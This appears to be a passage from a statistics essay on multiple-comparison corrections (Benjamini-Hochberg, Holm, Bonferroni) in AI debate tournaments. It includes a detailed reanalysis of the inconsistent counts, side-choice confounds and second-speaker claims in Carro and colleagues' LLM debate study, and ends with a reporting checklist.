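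The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not always control the FDR for two-sided tests of correlated normally distributed statistics, though statisticians had long believed it did. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a case in which the FDR is above 1.04% at a nominal 1%. The model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that at a nominal 5% the worst case is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided ones. As the nominal level q falls, the ratio of the worst-case FDR to q grows without limit, but slowly. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) gives an upper limit on the FDR proportional to q × log(1/q), so a low enough q keeps the FDR below any chosen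 target.

These constructions rely on very large numbers of tests and on a hidden factor shared by many test statistics, with effect sizes chosen to exploit that factor. None of them is a round robin. Most debate researchers would also care less about an FDR of 6.3% instead of 5% than about the power they would lose by dividing q by 5.83.

I would worry more about how much the false share varies between tournaments. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with an expected false share of 9%. When the correlations had a typical size (root mean square) of 0.1, the average stayed at 9%, but the standard deviation rose from 1.1 to 5.2 percentage points. For tests of all pairs of 20 debaters, the typical correlation is about 0.22. One lucky debater can then falsely appear better than several equals at once, so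 false positives come in groups. Head-to-head tests avoid this, as do the simultaneous intervals from the previous section, a familywise method that accounts for the correlations.

### Exact tests make the procedure cautious

The proof assumes that when the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is at or below 0.01 exactly 1% of the time. Exact binomial p-values can take only a few values, so the actual chance is often below 1%. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that the bound still holds for independent tests, but the FDR is then at most q × m₀/m rather than equal to it.

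The actual error rate can be far below the nominal level. Suppose six matchups between evenly matched debaters have 10 decisive trials each. A record of 9 to 1 has a p-value of 0.021, which is above the first threshold of 0.0083, so a rejection requires either a 10 to 0 record or at least three records of 9 to 1 or better. That happens in 1.2% of such tournaments, compared with the nominal level of 5%.

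One correction removes matchups with too few decisive trials ever to be significant, because they count towards m and lower the thresholds for the rest. In 1990 Robert Tarone proposed leaving such tests out of the Bonferroni count, and in 2005 Peter Gilbert adapted the idea to the FDR. If two of six matchups have only four or five decisive trials, removing them lowers m to 4 and raises the first threshold from 0.0083 to 0.0125. The decision to remove a matchup must depend only on its number of decisive trials, not on who won them.

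A finer correction replaces m times the cut-off with the expected number of false positives that the tests can produce at that cut-off. Suppose A leads B 9 to 1 and the other five matchups have eight decisive trials each. The usual formula gives 6 × 0.0215 = 0.129 expected false positives at A's p-value. But with eight trials, only an 8 to 0 result for either debater gives a p-value that low, and its probability is 0.0078 if the two are evenly matched. The correct total is 0.0215 + 5 × 0.0078 = 0.061, which roughly halves A's adjusted p-value. The simplest version of this correction doesn't guarantee FDR control. Mid-p values also recover some power, but they have the same weakness here as in a single matchup.

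### Naming the wrong leader

Two different models are probably never exactly equal, though the gap may be tiny. Williams and colleagues took this view of the states they compared. If so, every null hypothesis of equality is false, no rejection can be a false discovery, and the FDR is zero by definition. A researcher can still get the direction wrong by announcing that A beats B when B is slightly better.

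Suppose A's true win rate against B is 51% of decisive trials. With 40 decisive trials, the exact test gives a significant result 4.0% of the time, and 35% of those results wrongly favor B. If A's true win rate is 65%, a significant result in favor of B almost never happens.

Liu and colleagues count a rejection as an error if it names the wrong leader or if the two are equal. Under the conditions of their proof, the expected share of such errors is at most

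(q/2) × (1 + m₀/m)

which is q if all pairs are equal and q/2 if none are. Someone who doubts that any two debaters are exactly equal can therefore read a 5% FDR as a limit of about 2.5% on wrong leaders. The limit covers only the direction of each lead, not its size.

### Which tests belong together

A study with two debate formats and six matchups has twelve tests, and the researcher must decide whether they form one family or two. Suppose every p-value in the second format is above 0.2. Adding those six tests to the family in the table halves the thresholds, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then rejects three hypotheses instead of five.

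Adding easy tests does the reverse. Suppose the smallest p-value among six matchups is 0.02, which misses its threshold of 0.0083. The researcher then adds a fifth debater that loses heavily to everyone. There are now ten matchups, four of them with tiny p-values, so 0.02 ranks fifth and passes its new threshold of 0.025. The results among the original four debaters have not changed, but the four obvious discoveries have raised the threshold for a doubtful one. The FDR guarantee covers the family of ten matchups as a whole, so it does not apply to a report of only the original six.

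When the families have a similar mix of real and absent effects, correcting them separately or together makes much less difference for the FDR than for familywise methods. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of lead exposure in children with 35 outcomes in three groups. Hochberg's method, a familywise method related to Holm's, found six effects when they corrected each group separately and two when they corrected all 35 outcomes together. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found nine either way. *Controlling Error in Multiple Comparisons* (1994), an early report on the school test comparisons, describes this consistency as an advantage of the procedure.

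*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a large example of splitting tests into families. It uses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, to study whether formatting, length and vocabulary are associated with winning. The paper adds these features to a Bradley-Terry model and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 within each family.

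| Family | Tests | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting features, such as bold text and lists | 5 | 4 |
| Interactions between pairs of formatting features | 10 | 0 |
| Changes in models' ratings after adjusting for formatting | 116 | 87 |

The researchers treated the tests of thirteen features in a larger model as another family, and each set of tests on whether the associations changed in longer conversations as its own family. They did not test changes in rank, and they labelled their intervals for separate topics and tasks as exploratory and unadjusted.

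Correcting the three families in the table separately made the threshold for the interactions stricter. The smallest of the ten interaction p-values had to be 0.005 or lower. If the families had been combined, the roughly 90 rejections elsewhere would have raised the threshold for the next p-value to about 0.035. An interaction could then have become significant because many models' ratings had changed, which has no bearing on whether bold text works better under a heading.

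The 87 rating changes are also not independent. All 116 changes are calculated from the same five formatting estimates, and the size of a model's change has a correlation of -0.98 with how heavily it formats its answers. An error in the estimate for bold text would therefore shift many ratings together. At an FDR of 5%, about four of the 87 would be expected to be false discoveries, but with this much dependence the actual number could be close to zero or much higher than four.

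For a debate tournament, a sensible family is the set of tests behind one claim that readers might quote on its own, such as the tests for all matchups in one format under one judge. The researcher should define the family before seeing the results.

### Whether the global test should come first

Researchers don't need a significant global test before applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to individual matchups, though some require one. If all debaters are equal, every rejection is false, so controlling the FDR at 5% already limits the chance of any rejection to 5%. Also requiring a significant Bradley-Terry test can only remove discoveries, including the lopsided matchups in a cycle, which that test can't detect.

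Using the global test instead of correcting for multiple tests is worse. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and D is much weaker. The global test will almost always be significant because of D. If the researcher then tests each matchup at 5% without correction, at least one of the three matchups among A, B and C will give a false positive 11% of the time, with 40 decisive trials per matchup. This rate rises as more equally strong debaters are added.

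Joint and individual tests can also disagree. In the Compar:IA study, a joint likelihood-ratio test of all ten interactions was highly significant (a statistic of 60.6 with 10 degrees of freedom), but no single interaction survived correction. With so many votes, a joint test can detect that tiny interactions exist even when there isn't enough evidence to say which ones. Zilinskas and colleagues kept the simpler model because adding the interactions didn't improve its predictions.

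A first stage of global tests makes more sense when there are many families, such as one for each of 30 topics, and the researcher wants to examine matchups only in topics whose global test is significant. Error control then has to account for how the topics were selected. Lynch and Guo (2016) note that many methods for such hierarchies control the familywise error rate, but few control the FDR.

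### When one claim carries the decision

Benjamini and Hochberg themselves recommend familywise control when a researcher will choose a single winner from the significant results. Suppose 19 new debaters each face a baseline, and ten are much better than it while nine are equal to it. With independent tests and q = 5%, the FDR is 2.4%, but the list of significant improvements contains at least one false entry about 23% of the time. If someone then picks the cheapest debater on the list, or the one with the most surprising result, the chance of picking a false entry can exceed 2.4%, because false entries may be more likely to fit that criterion. Holm keeps the chance of any false entry at or below 5%, so the chance of picking one is also at most 5%, however the choice is made.

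A researcher who named debater A before the tournament can claim that A beats every other debater, without correcting for multiple tests, if every one of A's matchups is significant in A's favour at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one opponent is at least as good as A, and the test against that opponent wrongly favours A at most 5% of the time. This approach can have low power, because a single close opponent is enough to block the claim.

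Researchers who screen many matchups reply that familywise control misses too many real differences. With 190 matchups and 40 decisive trials each, Bonferroni requires 32 wins, which a debater with a true win rate of 70% reaches 11% of the time. If about half of the matchups are significant, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires only 28 wins, which the same debater reaches 58% of the time. In a simulation by Benjamini and Hochberg with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni found 42% of them and their procedure found 65%. With four tests, half of them real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%, so the choice matters less in a small tournament.

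Bonferroni correction reduces power, but leaving the tests uncorrected produces too many false discoveries. *HDS2 FDR*, a set of University of Helsinki course notes, simulates 1,000 tests, 100 of them with real effects. Uncorrected tests detect 90 of the real effects but also produce 49 false positives, while Bonferroni detects 27 and produces no false positives.

Debates between models are often cheap enough to rerun for a researcher to screen matchups first and confirm the results later. The researcher uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select promising matchups, then reruns them on new questions. Holm's correction then has to cover only the rerun matchups. If five of 190 matchups are rerun, Holm's first threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00026, and 29 wins in 40 debates are enough to pass it.

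## Applying the tests to one published debate tournament

Carro and colleagues applied matchup tests, a global test and a correction for multiple testing to one debate tournament. Their published figures strongly support the claim that the four debaters differ, with OpenAI's o3 in first place. But the figures are too inconsistent for a reader to verify that the debaters differ in all six matchups, and the evidence that speaking second is an advantage has another explanation.

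### The design

Carro and colleagues presented the study at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. They began with 300 questions that have no answer key: 250 moral dilemmas, such as whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe, and 50 contested matters of opinion. The four debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its prior belief. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the question was paraphrased. That left 145 questions, so the results apply to questions that all four models answer consistently.

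Every pair of debaters met twice on each question in each of two formats, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates. In the simultaneous format, each debater defended each answer once and the judge read every debate in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question across the six matchups. In the sequential format, the opening debater chose which answer to defend and its opponent had to defend the other. The opponent then opened the second debate and made its own choice. Since the judge could read these debates in only one order, there were 12 verdicts per question.

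Before choosing a side, the opener read a description of the judge's personality, written to conflict with the opener's own belief. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether models would defend their own beliefs or the view the judge seemed to favor, and found that they tended to defend the judge's apparent view. But the real judge did not have this personality and was instructed to be analytical and objective.

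### The recipe and the results

For each matchup, Carro and colleagues removed ties and ran a two-sided exact binomial test at the 0.05 level. They corrected these tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For the global test, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all results, counting ties as half-wins, and compared it with a coin-flip null on 3 degrees of freedom. They call this approach similar to that of Kenton and colleagues, whose published significance tests were permutation tests of judge accuracy.

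In the sequential format, five of the six matchups were significant after correction, with 358 decisive trials. In the simultaneous format, all six were significant, with 185 decisive trials. The global p-value was below 10^-16 in both formats.

The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the largest p-value is 0.05, so if all six uncorrected p-values are at or below 0.05, all six results remain significant after correction. The claim about the simultaneous format therefore depends only on the matchup with the largest p-value.

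### Six percentages and 185 trials

The table gives the published win rates for the simultaneous format. The last column gives the smallest number of decisive questions that could produce each rate, if the rate is a score over 145 questions with ties counted as half-wins.

| Matchup | Leader's win rate | Fewest decisive questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 87 |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 69% | 55 |
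| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 38 |
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 56% | 17 |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 17 |

If the percentages are decisive win rates, at least two of the six matchups could not have produced significant results. A rate of 56% needs about 280 decisive trials to be significant, but the six matchups had only 185 in total. Even if all 185 came from one matchup, a record of 104 to 81 would give p = 0.11.

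Now suppose the percentages are scores. A score of 56% over 145 questions means the leader won about 17 more questions than it lost, which could easily be significant if most of the other questions were ties. But the leads in the table add up to 246 questions, so at least that many questions must have been decisive. Rounding could reduce this minimum only to about 238, still well above 185.

The published Elo ratings fit the second reading better. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the six percentages as scores gives ratings of 112 for o3, 14 for Claude, -35 for GPT-4o and -91 for Gemini, close to the published ratings of 111, 13, -35 and -88, which included ties. If the percentages were win rates among decisive trials, and only 185 of the 870 trials were decisive, o3 would be about 40 points above Gemini instead of 199.

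One possible explanation for the number 185 is that the tests counted only complete sweeps, in which one debater won all four verdicts on a question. A 3 to 1 result would raise the leader's score but count as a tie in the test. A matchup with a score of 56% could then have 15 sweeps to 4, with p = 0.019. This would also explain why the simultaneous format had only about half as many decisive trials as the sequential one, since winning four verdicts out of four is harder than winning two out of two.

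The judge's consistency makes this explanation harder to accept. On average, 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on a question went to the same answer, so about 539 of the 3,480 verdicts went to the less popular one. Because the debaters swap sides, one of them can win more than half of the verdicts on a question only if the judge sometimes chooses the less popular answer. If the percentages are shares of verdicts, the judge must have done so about 516 times in favour of the stronger debater and only 23 times in favour of the weaker one. That is possible, but it leaves very little room for chance or position bias. The figures are easier to reconcile if the percentages count a 3 to 1 result on a question as a full win while the tests count only sweeps, but then the study used two definitions of a win.

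Another possible reading, that 185 counts the decisive debates in each matchup rather than questions, doesn't fit the judge's consistency. Each matchup had 290 simultaneous debates. If a debate is decisive when the same debater wins in both reading orders, the judge's consistency implies an average of at least 200 decisive debates per matchup. With 185 decisive debates, a score of 56% would correspond to a record of about 110 to 75 (p = 0.012). The 358 sequential trials can't be a figure for one matchup either, because each matchup had only 290 sequential debates.

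The matter would be settled by a table that lists, for each matchup, how many questions ended 4 to 0, 3 to 1, 2 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 4. It should be possible to compile one from the public repository of data and code that Carro and colleagues link to.

### The global test, recomputed

Readers can check the global result approximately from the percentages alone, assuming that each percentage is a score over 145 independent trials and that partial wins enter the likelihood as fractions.

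A model with a separate win rate for each matchup has a likelihood-ratio statistic of 98.5 on 6 degrees of freedom against the coin-flip null. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for 96.4 of this with 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 10^-20. This is consistent with the published p-value, which requires a statistic of at least 78.

If the percentages were win rates among decisive trials, they could not produce the published p-value. With 185 decisive trials spread evenly over the matchups and the rest counted as half-wins, the test statistic would be about 4 (p = 0.24). Using only the decisive trials would raise the statistic to only about 20 (p = 0.0001).

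The assumptions behind the statistic of 96.4 are false, but correcting them wouldn't overturn the result. Counting ties as half-wins makes the statistic too small, by a factor of about four if the decisive trials were sweeps. Related questions could make it too large. If the 34 groups of related questions were equal in size and the questions within each group were identical, there would be 34 independent questions instead of 145. The statistic would fall to about 23, and the p-value would still be 0.00005.

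The remaining 2.1 on 3 degrees of freedom measures how poorly a single strength per debater fits the results (p = 0.54). The largest discrepancies are for o3, which scored 80% against Gemini when the model predicted 76%, and 61% against Claude when it predicted 64%. Half-wins shrink this statistic too. Multiplying it by four gives about 8.6 and p = 0.04, so the fit may be worse than it appears, but percentages rounded to whole numbers are too coarse to tell.

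The ranking has to be tested separately. With 145 trials per matchup and no correction for ties, each rating difference has a standard error of about 21 Elo points. Simultaneous intervals for four debaters use a multiplier of 2.57, so a gap must reach about 55 points to be significant. o3 is clearly first, 98 points ahead of Claude. Gemini is last, though its 56-point gap to GPT-4o barely passes the threshold. Claude's 49-point lead over GPT-4o does not. If most trials were ties, the true standard errors are about half as large and the whole order is clear, which is another reason to want the counts.

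### When debaters choose their own sides

The sequential results are harder to interpret because debaters who preferred opposite answers did not swap sides. Suppose A and B debate whether to take a bribe. How the debate proceeds depends on whether they open with the same answer.

| | Both choose "take it" | A chooses "take it", B chooses "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| First debate | A opens with "take it", B defends "refuse" | A opens with "take it", B defends "refuse" |
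| Second debate | B opens with "take it", A defends "refuse" | B opens with "refuse", A defends "take it" |
| If the judge always picks "refuse" | A and B win one each | B wins both |

In the right-hand column, the exact binomial test counts a win for B, although B's only advantage was its choice of side.

Carro and colleagues don't report how often debaters chose opposite answers, but their other figures give a minimum. In the sequential format, 85.9% of the verdicts on a question went to the same answer on average, so about 245 of the 1,740 verdicts went to the less popular one. A debater who wins 2 to 0 after a real side swap has won once with each answer, which uses up one of those 245 verdicts. At most 245 of the 358 decisive trials can therefore have involved a side swap, and at least 113, almost a third, did not. (This assumes that a decisive trial is a question on which one debater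 won both debates.)

The five significant sequential matchups therefore show which debaters won more often when openers chose their own sides. Those debaters could have made better arguments, better choices of side, or both. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between formats. Gemini was rated 6 points above GPT-4o in the sequential debates and 53 points below it in the simultaneous ones. Carro and colleagues attribute such changes to the models' sensitivity to the format, but GPT-4o may have chosen less popular answers. Running the binomial test only on questions where both openers chose the same answer would remove this problem.

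### A judge with a favourite answer

The more common answer won an average of 85.9% of the 12 sequential verdicts on each question, compared with about 61% expected from coin tosses. This suggests that the answer being defended usually mattered more than which debater defended it. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part.

This complicates Carro and colleagues' best-known finding, that debaters are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. The judge and the debaters are all commercial chat models and may well share many moral views. If so, a debater defending its own belief is usually also defending the answer the judge already favours, and it would win more often even if its arguments were no better. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that went against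 the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues call this result paradoxical, but shared moral views could explain it.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking the judge each question several times before it reads any debate. If debaters still do better when arguing for their own beliefs on questions where the judge initially disagrees with them, shared opinions can't be the reason.

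### Does speaking second help?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. Each matchup had 290 debates, so they compared the second speaker's wins with a binomial distribution for 290 coin tosses. They report highly significant results in every matchup except o3 against Gemini.

To explain the distribution, Carro and colleagues note that the probability of exactly 145 wins out of 290 is about 5% and that of exactly 160 wins about 1%. These are probabilities of single counts, whereas the two-sided p-value for 160 wins is 0.09. The probability of one exact count is a poor measure of evidence because it becomes small for every count as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, even an equal split has a probability of 0.8%. Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least 163 wins out of 290. The 160 wins are only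 an illustration, and the counts that Carro and colleagues plot may be well above 163.

More seriously, the second speaker always defended the answer the opener had not chosen. In the left-hand column of the table above, the second speaker defends "refuse" both times and wins both debates, whether or not speaking second helps. The right-hand column does not have this problem, because the second speaker defends each answer once. For any one pair of debaters and question, the design can therefore balance the answers between the debaters or between the speaking positions, but not both.

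The misleading personality descriptions probably made this worse. Suppose an opener would normally refuse the bribe but reads that the judge is corrupt. It defends taking the bribe instead, which leaves the second speaker with "refuse". The real judge has no corrupt personality and prefers "refuse", so the second speaker wins. If this happened often, the second speaker would have a large advantage even if speaking order itself had no effect.

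The two debates on a question are also not independent. If the second speaker always won both or lost both, the 290 debates would carry as much information as 145 independent ones, and significance would require 170 wins instead of 163.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) provides better evidence for an advantage to speaking last. Liu, Liu and He sampled human debates from a debate website so that each side opened equally often and won the users' vote equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side that spoke last in 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 64%. Because they balanced the sides, a preference for one side can't explain this. But GPT-3.5 is an older model, and newer ones may behave differently.

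Two other studies that seem to disagree measured different things. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. But an advantage for the second speaker could largely cancel out in accuracy, because it helps the correct side when that side speaks second and hurts it when it speaks first. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that discuss a question and settle it by majority vote. The strong model had more influence on the final answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The later speakers in those groups also vote, whereas a debate judge doesn't take part in the argument.

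### One model for all the verdicts

A regression on individual verdicts could separate the effects of debater, answer and speaking order. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds that the judge picks yes would be

q + (s_yes - s_no) + d × x

where q is the judge's leaning on that question, s_yes and s_no are the strengths of the debaters defending yes and no, and d is the advantage of speaking second. The variable x is +1 if the debater defending yes speaks second and -1 if it speaks first. If q and d are both zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

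The model can distinguish d from q only if different debaters opened with different answers on enough questions. If every opener chose "yes" on every question, x would always be -1, and no analysis could distinguish a second-speaker advantage from a preference for "no". Assigning sides at random avoids this.

Researchers usually treat the question effects q as random draws from a common distribution, which makes this a mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, partly because the models estimate each item's difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the usual paired tests are special cases of a linear mixed model, and that clustered standard errors are too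 under an additional assumption. A debate researcher could therefore replace several separate tests with one model, though it would still need a term for debates that the judge read twice.

### A reporting checklist

Carro and colleagues reported more than most researchers do. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Most of the open questions about this tournament would disappear if the paper included the following:

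- The number of questions with each possible result in every matchup. With four verdicts per question, that means five counts from 4 to 0 down to 0 to 4.
- A definition of a trial and of a decisive trial, and whether each total covers one matchup or all of them.
- A label on every percentage that identifies it as a score, a decisive win rate or a share of verdicts, with its denominator.
- The name, record and uncorrected p-value of every matchup, including those that weren't significant. "Five of six" leaves readers to guess which matchup failed.
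- The global test's statistic and degrees of freedom, and how it handled ties. A bound such as 10^-16 gives readers little to check.
- Who chose the sides, and on how many questions the debaters really exchanged them.
- How often each speaking position defended the answer that the judge usually preferred.
- The judge's answers to the same questions without a debate, and any differences between the judge the debaters were told about and the real one.
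- A second analysis that treats groups of related questions as the unit. When Kotawala did this with the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the number of neighbouring pairs in the top ten that were too close to separate reliably rose from four of nine to six.
- Some human verdicts, if the claim is about persuading people. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a model judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters still produced a highly significant false result. Arawjo recommends using a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct the test for it, and the accompanying software requires at least 15 labels.
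- A data file with one row per verdict, listing the question and its group, the two debaters, their sides, who opened, the reading order and the judge's answer. With this file, readers can recompute every count and test above.
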